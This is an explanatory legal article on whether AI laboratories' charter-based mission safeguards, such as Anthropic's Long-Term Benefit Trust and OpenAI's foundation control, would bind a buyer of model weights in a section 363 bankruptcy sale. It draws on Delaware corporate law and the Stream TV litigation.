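# Bankruptcy sales of AI assets free of charter restrictions

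## Charter limits and bankruptcy sales: the basics

An American company that cannot pay its debts can file for bankruptcy and sell what it owns under a court's supervision. It usually does this under section 363 of the federal Bankruptcy Code, which allows sales outside the ordinary course of business after notice and a hearing. An AI laboratory's property would include its trained models, data and contracts for computing power.

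Some leading laboratories have also placed limits on themselves that ordinary companies do not have. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, have each written a public mission into their charters. A charter, formally the certificate of incorporation, is the public document that creates a company and sets its purposes and its owners' voting rights. No frontier lab with a mission in its charter is known to have gone through a bankruptcy sale, so whether such limits would restrain anyone afterward is untested. Under general law, the provisional answer is that the limits would mostly stay with the seller.

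### Binding the company and binding the asset

A charter limit is any restriction in a lab's charter on what it may do with its models. It binds the company and its directors, but it does not follow the models to a new owner as a mortgage follows a house. Suppose Anthropic sold the weights of Claude, the numbers that make up the trained model, to a competitor. Anthropic's charter would still bind Anthropic, but the competitor would run Claude under its own charter. This is true whether or not the seller is bankrupt.

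Someone who buys the company's stock, by contrast, gets the charter along with the company and has to follow it or amend it. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Anthropic's listing documents address the possibility that a person with no commitment to the mission acquires the special stock that elects most of the board. Directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions. This safeguard would not apply if the same person bought the model weights instead.

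Outside bankruptcy, section 271 of Delaware's corporation law requires the board and the holders of a majority of the voting stock to approve a sale of all or substantially all the assets. A charter can add a class vote, which forbids the sale unless holders of a named class of shares also agree. In bankruptcy, the court's approval replaces the stockholders'. The law firm Goodwin, in *Top 10 Questions About Bankruptcy Sales*, tells prospective buyers that the seller needs only to file a motion and win the court's approval. Goodwin is describing ordinary stockholder votes, but it is natural to infer that the court's approval would also replace a class vote written to protect a mission, since that is a stockholder vote too.

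Insolvency also changes whose interests the seller serves. In chapter 11, the part of the Code that companies use to reorganise or sell themselves, the existing management usually stays on as "debtor in possession", with a trustee's powers and duties. Mayer Brown's *Section 363 Sales Considerations* (2025) explains that the debtor then has a fiduciary duty to maximise value, so it typically markets the assets to as many buyers as possible. The directors may still be those a mission-minded stockholder chose, but creditors now have first claim on the sale proceeds.

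### The public benefit corporation and its balancing duty

Anthropic and OpenAI Group, OpenAI's operating company, are public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies that name a public benefit in their charters. Title 8, section 365 of the Delaware Code requires their directors to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the named benefit. The statute does not rank the three. A director meets this duty by making a decision that is informed, disinterested and not so poor that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it.

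That test is lenient. In *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic says the form gives its board "legal latitude". This seems right, because the statute does more to protect directors who favour the mission than to require them to favour it.

Few people can enforce the duty. Under section 367 of the same title, plaintiffs must own, individually or together, at least 2% of the company's shares or, if the company is listed, shares worth $2 million if that is less. Anthropic listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 at an offer price of $83, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). At that price, about 24,000 shares would have been enough. Users and the wider public have no claim, because directors owe them no duty on account of the public benefit. Creditors who own no stock cannot sue to enforce the duty either.

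OpenAI's charter is stricter on safety and security issues. Before OpenAI's restructuring, the campaign group Not For Private Gain warned that directors of a public benefit corporation owe no primary duty to the mission unless the certificate creates one. The certificate now creates one for these issues. Under the terms in the California Attorney General's *MOU Between OpenAI and California AG* (2025), a memorandum of understanding, OpenAI Group's board must consider only the mission when it decides them, and may not consider stockholders' financial interests. This is stronger than a duty to balance the two, but it binds only OpenAI Group's directors.

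### A lab's restraints, sorted by legal form

A lab's "commitments" take different legal forms, and the form determines who can enforce a restraint, who can rewrite it and whether it can bind a buyer.

The *purpose clause* states what the company is for. Anthropic's commits the company to developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. It is hard to think of a sale that these words plainly forbid. Willison (2026) compared the company's filed certificates and found that the wording has changed once. The 2021 version referred instead to humanity's "cultural, social and technological improvement". Anthropic's prospectus, as quoted in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, describes the *balancing duty* in almost the same words as the statute.

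OpenAI Group's certificate has an example of a *class vote* provision, a clause that protects the holder of its Class N stock from disproportionately harmful changes to the certificate or bylaws, including changes made through a merger. Because the clause covers changes to the company's rules, it would not by its terms cover a sale of the models for cash.

Anthropic and OpenAI both rely mainly on the *right to appoint directors*. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company must publish before selling shares to the public, on 26 October. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of five trustees with no financial stake in the company, holds one Class T share that elects four of the seven directors. A company belonging to the seven co-founders holds one Class F share with 50.1% of the vote on most matters. The first draft of the filing had no founder share,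 according to Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026). International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* reports that if fewer than three founders remain for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day transition begins, after which Anthropic redeems the founder share for nothing. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the Trust. OpenAI's arrangement is simpler. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints every director of OpenAI Group and can replace them at any time, according to the company's *Our structure*.

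A *contract or licence term* sits outside the charter, and the counterparty can enforce it. Anthropic's largest contracts are commercial. For example, it has agreed to spend $111 billion on Google's cloud computing "regardless of actual usage", according to a Wall Street Journal passage that thezvi quotes. A safety promise could also be written as a contract term, which an outside party could sue to enforce. An *undertaking to a state official* is rarer, but OpenAI gave several to the attorneys general of California and Delaware as a condition of its restructuring.

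A *statute* binds anyone who falls within its terms, so it is the only form on the list that can bind a buyer without anyone's agreement. The statutes most certain to matter in a sale concern foreign investment and antitrust, not AI safety. If a foreign company bid for Anthropic's models, Goodwin's guide indicates that the sale might need review by the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States. A large enough purchase by any buyer would need antitrust clearance under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act.

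The remaining kind of commitment is the *published safety policy*, which includes most promises to pause or slow down. On the day of the listing, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised that "we will pace the training and deployment of AI systems" for as long as safety requires. He made the promise in a message, reported in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, and the company can revise it in another message. The registration statement is more guarded. On thezvi's reading, Anthropic will accept outside evaluators inside the company without waiting for other companies to do the same, but will slow frontier development only if the rest of the industry does.

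OpenAI's best-known pledge of this sort is to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that comes close to artificial general intelligence first. The pledge appears in the OpenAI Charter, which AGORA's *OpenAI Charter* summarises. Despite its name, the Charter is a published statement of principles, not part of the certificate of incorporation. It has since gained some legal footing because, according to Delaware News (2025), the state's news service, OpenAI promised Delaware that the new corporation would use those principles in carrying out the mission. It is unclear how much weight a court would give a promise to use principles.

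One power to pause a release rests on more than company policy. *OpenAI has deleted the word 'safely' from its mission* (The Week, 2026) describes a safety and security committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board that can require measures, which might include halting a release. This power was one of the conditions of the restructuring, so OpenAI cannot simply remove it. By comparison, OpenAI needed no outsider's consent to change the mission statement in its annual tax filings, and Fortune (2026) counted six changes across nine of them.

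| Legal form | Who can enforce it | Who can change it | Does a buyer of the models take it on? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose clause | Stockholders, with difficulty | Board and stockholders, by amending the charter | No |
| Balancing duty | Stockholders above the ownership threshold | Board and stockholders, by leaving the public benefit form | No |
| Class vote | Holders of the class | Usually only with the class's consent | No |
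| Right to appoint directors | The holder of the right | Whoever the charter empowers to amend it | No |
| Contract or licence term | The counterparty | The parties together | Generally only if the buyer takes over the contract |
| Undertaking to a state official | The official | The official and the company | Not automatically; the official may press for a new one |
| Published safety policy | Nobody directly | The company | No |
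| Statute | The government, sometimes private plaintiffs | The legislature | Yes, if the buyer falls within its terms |

### Who gets paid, and in what order

When a company files for bankruptcy, all its property, including its model weights, data, cash and contract rights, becomes the estate, which is then distributed under the Bankruptcy Code. Shares in the company are not part of the estate because they belong to the stockholders. After a bankruptcy sale of Anthropic's models, the Trust would therefore still hold its Class T share and elect directors, but the company would no longer own the models.

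Secured creditors, the lenders with a claim on particular assets, are paid first, from the value of those assets, up to what they are owed. Next come administrative claims, which are the costs of the bankruptcy itself, such as lawyers, bankers and supplies bought after the filing. Unsecured creditors share what remains, with some wages and taxes paid before the rest. Stockholders receive money only if every creditor has been paid in full or has agreed to take less.

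A hypothetical example shows how this affects incentives. A lab sells all its assets for $10 billion. It owes $6 billion to fully secured lenders, $0.5 billion in administrative costs and $12 billion to unsecured creditors. The unsecured creditors divide the remaining $3.5 billion, getting about 29 cents on the dollar, and the stockholders get nothing. If the lab had chosen a more careful buyer at $9 billion, the unsecured creditors would have received about 21 cents on the dollar. They would have borne the full $1 billion cost of protecting the lab's mission, which they never agreed to support.

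Anthropic is far from this position. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments on 30 September 2026, before an offering that raised $81.3 billion. According to The Tech Portal, it owes $69.8 billion within twelve months on its purchase and lease commitments. But those commitments total about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. A bankrupt company can reject contracts it no longer wants, and Mayer Brown notes that this typically leaves the other party with an unsecured claim for damages. If Anthropic went bankrupt, cloud and chip suppliers could well be its largest group of creditors.

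The special shares that protect the mission have no place in the order of payment. According to thezvi, the Class T share carries no economic rights, and Legal 500 reports the same of the founders' Class F share. Their holders can vote but have no money at stake, and bankruptcy gives the most influence to people who do.

### The steps of a section 363 sale

Goodwin's illustrative timeline allows one to two months before the bankruptcy filing for the company to market the assets and pick a stalking horse, the first bidder, whose signed offer sets the floor for the auction. The stalking horse negotiates which assets are for sale and on what terms, and later bidders usually have to work from its contract. Anyone who wants a safety condition in the final deal would therefore do best to raise it during these negotiations.

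In return for bidding first, the stalking horse gets a fee if someone outbids it. *The Art of the Auction* (Lepene and Wang, 2025) puts the normal range at 2% to 4% of the price, plus some expenses. Goodwin reports that many courts, including Delaware's, cap the fee at 3% of the cash price. The fee usually ranks as an administrative claim.

After filing, the company asks the court to approve bidding procedures. The hearing on this motion typically comes at least 21 days later, unless the company shows cause for an earlier date. The procedures set the deadlines, the deposit (commonly 5% to 10% of the bid) and the proof of funds required of bidders. They also name the parties the company will consult when comparing bids. Lepene and Wang list the lender financing the bankruptcy, the creditors' committee and occasionally the U.S. Trustee (the Justice Department's bankruptcy watchdog), none of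 whom represents a lab's public benefit.

Bids are typically due 20 to 40 days after the procedures order. If at least one qualified rival bids, the auction follows within about a week, and the company names the winner a day or two later. It must choose the "highest or otherwise best" bid, but has considerable discretion in deciding which bid that is. Bidders can choose which assets to buy, so a bidder may take the weights and leave unwelcome contracts behind.

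The sale hearing comes 3 to 10 days after the auction. Objections are due 3 to 7 days before the hearing, which can leave an opponent almost no time to study the winning bidder. The company must present evidence that it ran the process in good faith and at arm's length. If the judge agrees and one of five statutory conditions holds, the sale order transfers the assets "free and clear," meaning that other people's interests in the property do not bind the buyer.

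Without an objection, the order becomes final after 14 days, and the court can waive that period so the parties can close immediately. Goodwin's intervals add up to six weeks to three months from the first motion to a final order, in line with Mayer Brown's estimate of 30 to 90 days for the whole process. An opponent who appeals must also persuade a court to halt the sale during the appeal. Otherwise, section 363(m) of the Code protects a buyer the court has found to have acted in good faith, even if the appeal succeeds. The seller typically liquidates shortly after closing.

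## Choosing the route: foreclosure, receivership or bankruptcy

A section 363 sale is one of several ways an insolvent lab's models could reach a buyer. A lender could foreclose on them, the lab could hand its property to a private liquidator, or a court outside bankruptcy could put a receiver in charge. Each route requires different people's consent, so the choice can decide whether a class vote written to protect a mission has any effect. In the leading Delaware case, a dispute over 3D television technology, such a vote stopped a deal that an insolvent company's board had made with its lenders, but it probably cannot stop a sale that a bankruptcy court approves.

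### The routes compared

Lenders who take collateral other than land usually rely on Article 9 of the Uniform Commercial Code, which every state has enacted. If the borrower defaults, Article 9 allows the lender to sell the collateral without going to court, as long as it gives notice and conducts the sale in a commercially reasonable way. A cloud provider that lent money against a lab's model weights could use this route.

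A company starts an assignment for the benefit of creditors by transferring its property to an assignee, who sells it and divides the proceeds among the creditors. State law governs the process. Jackson and Bambrick's *Assignments for the Benefit of Creditors* describes Delaware's statutes on it as "relatively sparse".

A receiver takes charge of a company's property under a court order. The Delaware Code's *Insolvency; Receivers and Trustees* allows any creditor or stockholder of an insolvent corporation to ask the Court of Chancery, the state's business court, to appoint one. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a share of stock, so it could presumably request a receiver if Anthropic became insolvent. Federal courts also appoint receivers, typically in lawsuits by lenders or regulators.

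Bankruptcy offers two versions of the section 363 sale. In chapter 7 a trustee takes over and liquidates the company, while in chapter 11 management usually stays and runs the sale. The company itself nearly always files for bankruptcy. Creditors can file an involuntary petition, but fewer than one bankruptcy in a thousand begins this way, according to court statistics cited by the law firm Schulte Roth & Zabel.

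| Route | Who starts it | Votes needed | Does the buyer get a free and clear order? | Speed | Publicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 9 foreclosure | A secured creditor, after a default | None by stockholders if the creditor acts alone | No order, but the sale removes the creditor's own lien and those ranking below it | Often weeks | Low; notice goes to the company and certain other lenders |
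| Assignment for the benefit of creditors | The company | The board's, and possibly the stockholders' | Generally no; lenders must release their liens | Weeks to months | Varies by state |
| State receivership | In Delaware, a creditor or stockholder | None to appoint the receiver | Under Delaware's statute, only in narrow circumstances | Usually months | Public court file |
| Federal receivership | A party to a federal lawsuit | None to appoint the receiver | Possible, on less settled authority than in bankruptcy | Usually months | Public court file |
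| Chapter 7 | The company, or rarely its creditors | The board's to file; none by stockholders on the sale | Yes, if a statutory condition holds | Often one to three months | Public court file |
| Chapter 11 | The company, or rarely its creditors | The board's to file; none by stockholders on the sale | Yes, if a statutory condition holds | Typically 30 to 90 days, longer if contested | High; the seller markets the assets and the court holds hearings |

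A chapter 7 trustee can move quickly. The trustee for Canoo, an electric-vehicle maker, signed a purchase agreement on 4 March 2025, and the bankruptcy court approved it 36 days later (Noreika, 2026). Noreika, the district judge who heard the appeal, issued her opinion almost a year after the sale order.

Bankruptcy attracts buyers mainly because of the free and clear order. A Delaware receiver can offer something similar only if a lien is disputed and the property will lose value during the dispute. The Court of Chancery can then order a sale "clear of all encumbrances" and hold the proceeds until it decides who should have them. Model weights might well lose value during a dispute as newer models appear, but a receiver would still need a disputed lien.

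It is unclear whether a class vote would bind a receiver. Under the Delaware Code, the receiver takes title to the company's property by operation of law and can do anything the company could have done. The veto holder could argue that the company could not have sold without the vote, so the receiver cannot either. A buyer would answer that the company no longer owns the assets, so its charter does not govern their sale. The buyer seems to have the better argument, because title passes without any act by the company.

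A bankruptcy filing generally displaces the other routes. It automatically halts foreclosures and lawsuits against the company, and a receiver or assignee must normally return the company's property. A lab's management could therefore respond to a foreclosure by filing for bankruptcy, although a court will dismiss the case if it finds that the company filed in bad faith.

### Stockholder votes on sales and loans

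Section 271 of the Delaware Code's *Sale of Assets, Dissolution and Winding Up* requires a stockholder vote when a company wants to "sell, lease or exchange" substantially all of its assets. The company must give stockholders at least 20 days' notice of the meeting. The assets of a wholly owned subsidiary count as the parent's own for this purpose, so a lab could not avoid the vote by having such a subsidiary hold and sell its weights.

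Under section 272, a board can pledge all the company's assets to a lender without a stockholder vote, unless the charter requires one. A lab's board could therefore borrow against the model weights without asking the stockholders. If the lab later defaulted, the lender would want the weights, and the stockholders might for the first time claim a right to vote. The issue in the Stream TV litigation was whether stockholders have that right.

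### Stream TV, 2020 to 2022: the class vote prevails

Stream TV Networks, a Delaware corporation founded in 2009, developed technology for watching 3D video without special glasses. It raised about $160 million from investors but had no revenue after eleven years. The Rajan family controlled it through 19 million Class B shares with ten votes each. The charter required a majority vote of the Class B shares for any "sale, lease or other disposition" of all or substantially all of the company's assets or intellectual property, and for exclusive licences covering substantially all of the intellectual property. These provisions protected the family's control rather than a public mission, but an AI lab could give the same veto to a stockholder committed to its mission.

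Stream had pledged all its assets to two lenders. SLS Holdings VI, the senior lender, had lent $6 million, and Hawk Investment Holdings, the junior lender, had lent more than £50 million. By the end of February 2020 Stream had defaulted on both loans. It also owed trade creditors more than $16 million, had missed payroll at least once and had fallen behind on the fees that kept its patents in force. In March four outside directors joined the board and SLS sued to foreclose.

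Two of the outside directors, acting as a board committee, approved a deal on 6 May. Stream would transfer all its assets to SeeCubic, a new company the lenders had set up, and the lenders would cancel their debts. Stream would receive one million SeeCubic shares, and its Class A stockholders, apart from the Rajans and their affiliates, could exchange their shares for SeeCubic shares at no cost. The Class B stockholders did not vote on the deal.

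The Rajans tried to undo it. The Court of Chancery later found that they had backdated a document purporting to remove the outside directors. They also tried to take prototype technology out of a storage facility in the Netherlands. When the lenders offered them better terms, the brothers asked for jobs, pay and coverage of their legal costs. Any stockholder with a veto has this kind of leverage, whether or not the veto exists to protect a mission.

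Stream sued in September 2020 to block the deal and initially lost in the Court of Chancery. Reder (2023) explains Vice Chancellor Travis Laster's reasoning in *Delaware Supreme Court Requires Stockholder Vote to Approve Company's Transfer*. Laster found that judges had traditionally allowed the directors of an insolvent company to transfer its assets to creditors without a stockholder vote, and that section 271 had not removed this power. He interpreted the charter's class-vote provision the same way because its wording resembled the statute's.

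Laster also argued that stockholders whose shares are worthless have no reason to approve a transfer to lenders. He added that if lenders needed stockholder approval after a default, a careful lender would insist on a vote before making the loan, even though section 272 allows the board to pledge the assets without one. This is a serious objection to any veto that survives insolvency, because lenders who fear the veto may charge more or refuse to lend.

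In early 2021, while SeeCubic was seeking a final judgment, Stream and the Rajans filed for chapter 11 bankruptcy, which paused the lawsuit. The bankruptcy court dismissed the bankruptcy case as a bad-faith attempt to gain a "tactical litigation advantage". A federal district court upheld the dismissal that December (Bloomberg Law, *Stream TV Loses District Court Appeal of Chapter 11 Dismissal*, 2021). By then Laster had made his ruling permanent, and Stream had appealed to the Delaware Supreme Court.

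The Supreme Court reversed in June 2022. Justice Valihura (2022), in *Stream TV Networks, Inc. v. SeeCubic, Inc.*, wrote that Laster should have started with the charter instead of the statute. A charter is a contract between the company and its stockholders, so the court gave its words their ordinary meaning. After consulting several dictionaries, it concluded that "other disposition" plainly covers handing over all of a company's assets to settle its debts, so the deal required a Class B vote. SeeCubic argued that the phrase should mean something like the "sale" and "lease" listed beside it, but the court considered the words too clear to need narrowing.

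The court then rejected an insolvency exception to section 271. It accepted that under old treatises and decisions from at least fifteen states, directors alone could dispose of an insolvent company's assets, but it found no Delaware decision adopting that rule. At common law, selling all the assets of a healthy company had required every stockholder's consent. Delaware replaced that requirement with a majority vote in 1917, in a statute that covered "every corporation" and made no exception for insolvent ones. The court concluded that this statute had ended any insolvency exception that might have existed in Delaware. It did not need this conclusion, because it had already decided the case on the charter, but lower courts are unlikely to disregard it.

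The decision concerned a deal Stream's board had made. SLS's foreclosure suit was still pending, and Valihura noted that section 271 did not bar it. Nobody had argued that a foreclosure through the courts needs a stockholder vote. A class vote like Stream's can therefore stop a board from handing the assets to lenders by agreement, but the decision gives little reason to think it could stop the lenders from foreclosing on their own.

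The victory was awkward to put into effect because SeeCubic already had the assets. Montgomery (2022) reported in *Chancery Mulls Post-Appeal Stream TV Order Unwinding* on concerns in the Court of Chancery that reversing the transfer could become "a costly and vexing round trip".

### The 2023 amendment to section 272

Reder concluded that the decision left Stream's lenders without a way to foreclose. He suggested that future lenders might have to accept less collateral or insist on stockholder approval before lending. His conclusion overstates the ruling, given what the court wrote about foreclosure suits. But lenders and boards often prefer a negotiated transfer to a lawsuit, and the decision made such transfers riskier.

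In 2023, Delaware amended section 272 so that stockholders have no vote under section 271 in two cases. The first is when a secured lender enforces its rights without the company's consent, whether under Article 9 or other law. The second is when the board agrees to a sale, to the lender or someone else, that reduces or eliminates the secured debt. This second exception applies only if the collateral is worth no more than the debt that the sale cancels.

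Suppose a lab owes $6 billion on a loan secured by all its assets, chiefly its model weights. If the assets are worth $5 billion, the board can transfer them to the lender in full settlement of the loan without a stockholder vote under section 271. If they are worth $8 billion, this exception does not apply. The value of a frontier model is hard to establish, especially when its owner is short of money, so the board and a stockholder opposed to the deal could easily disagree about whether the assets are worth more than the debt.

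An opponent of the sale would have to act quickly. A stockholder can ask a court to block the sale before it closes, but after closing, the Delaware Code protects a buyer who gave value and acted in good faith, even if the assets turn out to be worth more than the cancelled debt. Stockholders could still claim damages from directors, officers or other stockholders for breach of fiduciary duty, but damages would do little for someone concerned about the safe handling of the models.

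The amendment also provides that a charter provision requiring a stockholder vote on a sale, lease or exchange does not apply to these transactions unless it expressly covers them, if the provision first took effect on or after 1 August 2023. If a new lab copied Stream's class vote word for word, the vote might therefore not stop a transfer like the one in 2020, provided that the collateral was worth no more than the debt. A lab can keep the vote by expressly covering these transactions in its charter. The rule does not cover older provisions, so an older class vote worded like Stream's should still apply to a negotiated transfer.

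### Section 303 and sales outside a plan

Many chapter 11 cases end with a plan, a scheme for paying creditors that they vote on and the court approves, but a section 363 sale can take place without one. Section 303 of Delaware's corporation law allows a company in bankruptcy to act on a court's orders without a further vote of its directors or stockholders. An important question is whether this covers a sale outside a plan.

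The wording of Delaware's section 303 suggests that it also covers sales made outside a plan. The company may carry out "any decrees and orders" of the bankruptcy court, and its listed powers include the power to "transfer all or part of its assets". Neither phrase is limited to plans. The section applies once there is an "order for relief", the formal start of bankruptcy protection. According to the legislative notes to section 301 of the Bankruptcy Code, published by GovInfo, a voluntary petition counts as that order. Delaware's section 303 is therefore available from the first day if a lab files voluntarily, but only once the court grants the petition if its creditors file.

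A trustee, or certain officers or representatives if there is no trustee, can exercise these powers "with like effect" as if every director and stockholder had approved. That wording is especially damaging to a class vote because the holders of the protected class are among the stockholders whom the law treats as having approved the sale.

A veto holder might point to the words "as permitted by this chapter", which follow the references to asset transfers and mergers. On this argument, the company can transfer its assets only as Delaware law would otherwise permit, which means with the class vote. But the words may apply only to mergers. Even if they also apply to asset transfers, the deemed approval of every stockholder should satisfy the requirement.

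Federal law supports the same conclusion, because section 363 does not mention a stockholder vote. Opponents can still object at the hearing, since section 303 takes effect only through the court's order and does not require the court to approve anything. But they would have to persuade the judge that the sale is bad, which is harder than voting against it.

Stream TV's second bankruptcy offered a chance to test these arguments against a class vote that the state's highest court had already enforced.

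### Stream TV, 2023 to 2025: SeeCubic buys the assets

Stream filed for chapter 11 again on 15 March 2023, this time in Pennsylvania, along with its subsidiary Technovative Media. Mathu Rajan ran the company for almost ten months, until the court removed him and appointed William Homony as trustee in January 2024. Homony found a business with no employees, no products to sell and no manufacturing. The company's bankruptcy lawyers were already claiming more than $3 million.

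Homony first asked Visual Semiconductor, a company headed by Rajan, to finance the continuing litigation against the lenders. Visual Semiconductor did not provide the money, so Homony settled. The settlement, which the court approved in June 2024, gave Hawk an allowed secured claim of $180 million on behalf of the lenders. SeeCubic could make a credit bid of up to $150 million, paying by cancelling debt instead of in cash. That bid would open the auction, but SeeCubic would not receive the usual fee if someone outbid it.

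In return, the lenders agreed to a carve-out, which set aside for other creditors money that the lenders would otherwise have received. It consisted of $7.5 million in cash, 10% of any price above $150 million, and the rights to a $1 million bond that Stream had posted in the Delaware litigation. Judge Chan (2025), in *In re Stream TV Networks, Inc., et al*, valued the carve-out at nearly $10 million.

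Homony's investment bank, SSG Advisors, contacted about 550 potential buyers. Only two signed the confidentiality agreement needed to see detailed information: Visual Semiconductor and a firm whose principal had invested in Visual Semiconductor. Neither made a qualifying bid. This is not surprising, since a cash buyer would have had to offer more than $150 million for a business that had not operated for several years. The bid deadline of 2 December 2024 was also only 12 days after the court approved the bidding procedures. However, SSG had sent out its first advertisement before that approval, and Rajan hardly needed more time to understand the business.

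No rival bid came in, so Homony cancelled the auction, and the court approved the sale to SeeCubic, the lenders' company, on 9 December 2024. SeeCubic acquired substantially all of Stream's assets when the purchase closed on 3 January 2025, more than four and a half years after the first deal. In 2020 Stream and its Class A stockholders had stood to receive shares in SeeCubic. The judge described the 2024 price as consisting only of the credit bid and the carve-out.

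Chan found that the sale had a sound business purpose, a fair price, adequate notice and a buyer acting in good faith. Rajan's company and Rembrandt 3D, a technology company that had licensed intellectual property to Stream, argued that SeeCubic had previously tried to obtain the assets by improper means. Chan replied that the good-faith test concerns a buyer's conduct during the sale, such as fraud or collusion with other bidders. The transfer that the Delaware Supreme Court had invalidated therefore did not disqualify SeeCubic.

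The opinion does not discuss the Class B vote or cite section 303. None of the objections that Chan describes relies on the vote, although Rajan led one of the objecting companies and his family had won the Delaware appeal on that ground. The case shows that a company with an enforceable class vote can end up selling its assets in bankruptcy without one. It is not a ruling that bankruptcy overrides the vote, so another judge would be free to consider that question afresh.

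Rembrandt did better because it had its own contractual rights. It argued that Stream's technology depended on licences from Rembrandt and Philips, the Dutch electronics company, and that Stream could not transfer either licence. The sale contract excluded the intellectual property of both companies. SeeCubic mainly bought Technovative's subsidiaries, together with a piece of equipment in China. Rembrandt could still sue SeeCubic if it used Rembrandt's technology without permission. If a lab had built its models with technology licensed on similar terms, the licensor might be better able to restrain the buyer than a stockholder with a veto would be.

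### The appeals to date

Visual Semiconductor and Rembrandt appealed the sale order, filing their first notice before the court had entered the order. Rembrandt had earlier appealed the order on the trustee's settlement with the lenders, and Visual Semiconductor had appealed the order on the bidding procedures.

Rembrandt had three appeals pending in the federal district court when it settled with Homony in June 2025, according to *In re Stream TV Networks, Inc. et al* (U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania, 2025). It agreed to end its part in them and to reduce its claim against Stream from about $1.2 billion to $1 million, in return for $100,000 in cash and other terms. Judge Baker approved the settlement on 31 October 2025. He refused Homony's separate request for a judgment requiring SeeCubic to cover certain costs of the dispute with Rembrandt.

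Visual Semiconductor was not a party to that settlement, so its appeals could continue. No later ruling on them has been found. Even a strong appeal would have to contend with section 363(m), which protects good-faith buyers, because the court found good faith and the sale closed within a month. *Validity of an Avoidance Claim Sale* (Cook, 2017) reports that the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Pennsylvania and Delaware, dismissed a sale appeal as moot because the challengers had not obtained a stay. *Kevin S. Wang v. Jay S. Hellman* (Falanga) summarises a 2025 decision in which the Second Circuit held that challenges to sale orders were moot because the purchaser had acted in good faith.

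The appeals are also unlikely to settle whether bankruptcy overrides a class vote. Appellate courts generally do not consider arguments that nobody raised in the lower court, and the class vote is not among the objections Chan recorded.

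## Whether the charter can block a bankruptcy filing

A class vote probably cannot stop a sale that a bankruptcy court approves, so the drafters of a lab's charter might try to use one to keep the company out of bankruptcy. The charter would forbid a bankruptcy filing unless a mission trust or the holders of a special class of shares agreed. Bankruptcy courts have often refused to enforce such vetoes when a lender held them, but they disagree about vetoes held by investors. No court is known to have ruled on a veto that protects a public mission.

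### Who decides to file

The Bankruptcy Code lets a company file a petition but does not specify who may file on its behalf. In *Price v. Gurney* (1945), the Supreme Court held that local law determines who may file. For a Delaware corporation, that means the state's corporation law and the company's charter. If the people who filed lacked authority when they filed, the bankruptcy court must dismiss the case, as the Fifth Circuit Court of Appeals explained in *In re Franchise Services of North America, Incorporated* (King, 2018).

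In Delaware the board normally decides whether to file for bankruptcy, without a stockholder vote. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the directors, so those directors could block a filing without any special veto. But they would have to decide as directors with duties to the company and its stockholders, not as the Trust's delegates.

Courts sometimes let a bankruptcy case continue even though the filing lacked a required approval. In 2003 an Oregon bankruptcy court did so for a hotel company because the owners approved the filing afterwards. In 1996 a New York court let a case continue without the required unanimous stockholder vote because it found that the dissenting stockholder had an improper motive.

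### Vetoes held by lenders

*In re Lake Michigan Beach Pottawattamie Resort LLC* (Barnes, 2016) concerned a holiday resort in Michigan that defaulted on its debts in 2015. Its lender, BCL-Bridge Funding, agreed to wait two months for about $2.6 million. In return, the resort made BCL a "special member" whose consent it needed to file for bankruptcy or sell all its assets. BCL put in no capital and had no share of the profits, and the agreement said BCL could consider only its own interests. The resort missed the new deadline and filed without BCL's consent, one day before a foreclosure sale.

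Barnes, a bankruptcy judge in Illinois, refused to dismiss the case. He accepted that a lender may choose a "blocking director", whose vote the company needs before it can file for bankruptcy. This arrangement is common in property finance. But such a director still owes the usual duties to the company, and so must sometimes vote for bankruptcy against the lender's wishes. Because BCL's agreement had removed those duties, Barnes held that the veto was void under both bankruptcy policy and Michigan law.

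Two months later, a Delaware bankruptcy judge reached the same result on starker facts. Intervention Energy, an oil and gas company, owed about $140 million on secured notes to EIG, an investment fund. After a default, EIG offered to waive its rights if the company raised $30 million in new equity. EIG also required the company to sell it one ownership unit for $1 and to make any bankruptcy filing subject to the approval of every unit holder. EIG then held one of 22,000,001 units. The company filed for bankruptcy in May 2016 without EIG's approval.

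Carey (2016), in *In re Intervention Energy Holdings, LLC*, reasoned that federal policy guarantees a business access to bankruptcy and that courts have long refused to enforce a borrower's promise not to file. He considered EIG's unit equivalent to such a promise because its only purpose was to block a filing and its holder was mainly a creditor that owed no duty to anyone but itself. Carey did not decide whether Delaware law allowed the veto, because federal policy would override it anyway. He disagreed with a 2010 ruling by an appellate panel in the Tenth Circuit that had upheld an outright ban on filing.

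Both borrowers were limited liability companies. Delaware lets such a company eliminate its members' fiduciary duties, but a corporation cannot waive the duty of loyalty, as Goffman and Okike (2017) point out in *A Golden Share and the Conflict Between Freedom of Contract*. A lab organised as a corporation therefore could not release its directors from that duty. Stockholders, by contrast, generally owe no fiduciary duties unless they control the company.

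### Vetoes held by investors

Franchise Services of North America was once among the continent's largest car rental companies. In 2012 a subsidiary of the investment bank Macquarie bought all its preferred stock for $15 million. The stock would have converted into 49.76% of the company. As a condition of the deal, Franchise Services reincorporated in Delaware in May 2013 and adopted a charter that required the preferred and common stockholders to approve any bankruptcy petition in separate votes. The business it had bought with Macquarie's help was bankrupt within a year. Franchise Services filed its own petition in 2017 without holding either vote because it feared the stockholders would refuse.

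The company argued that Macquarie was really a creditor because it claimed $3 million in unpaid fees. King found it hard to believe that anyone would invest $15 million to secure payment of a $3 million bill. The Fifth Circuit held that federal law does not take away a genuine stockholder's vote just because the stockholder is also an unsecured creditor, and affirmed the dismissal of the bankruptcy.

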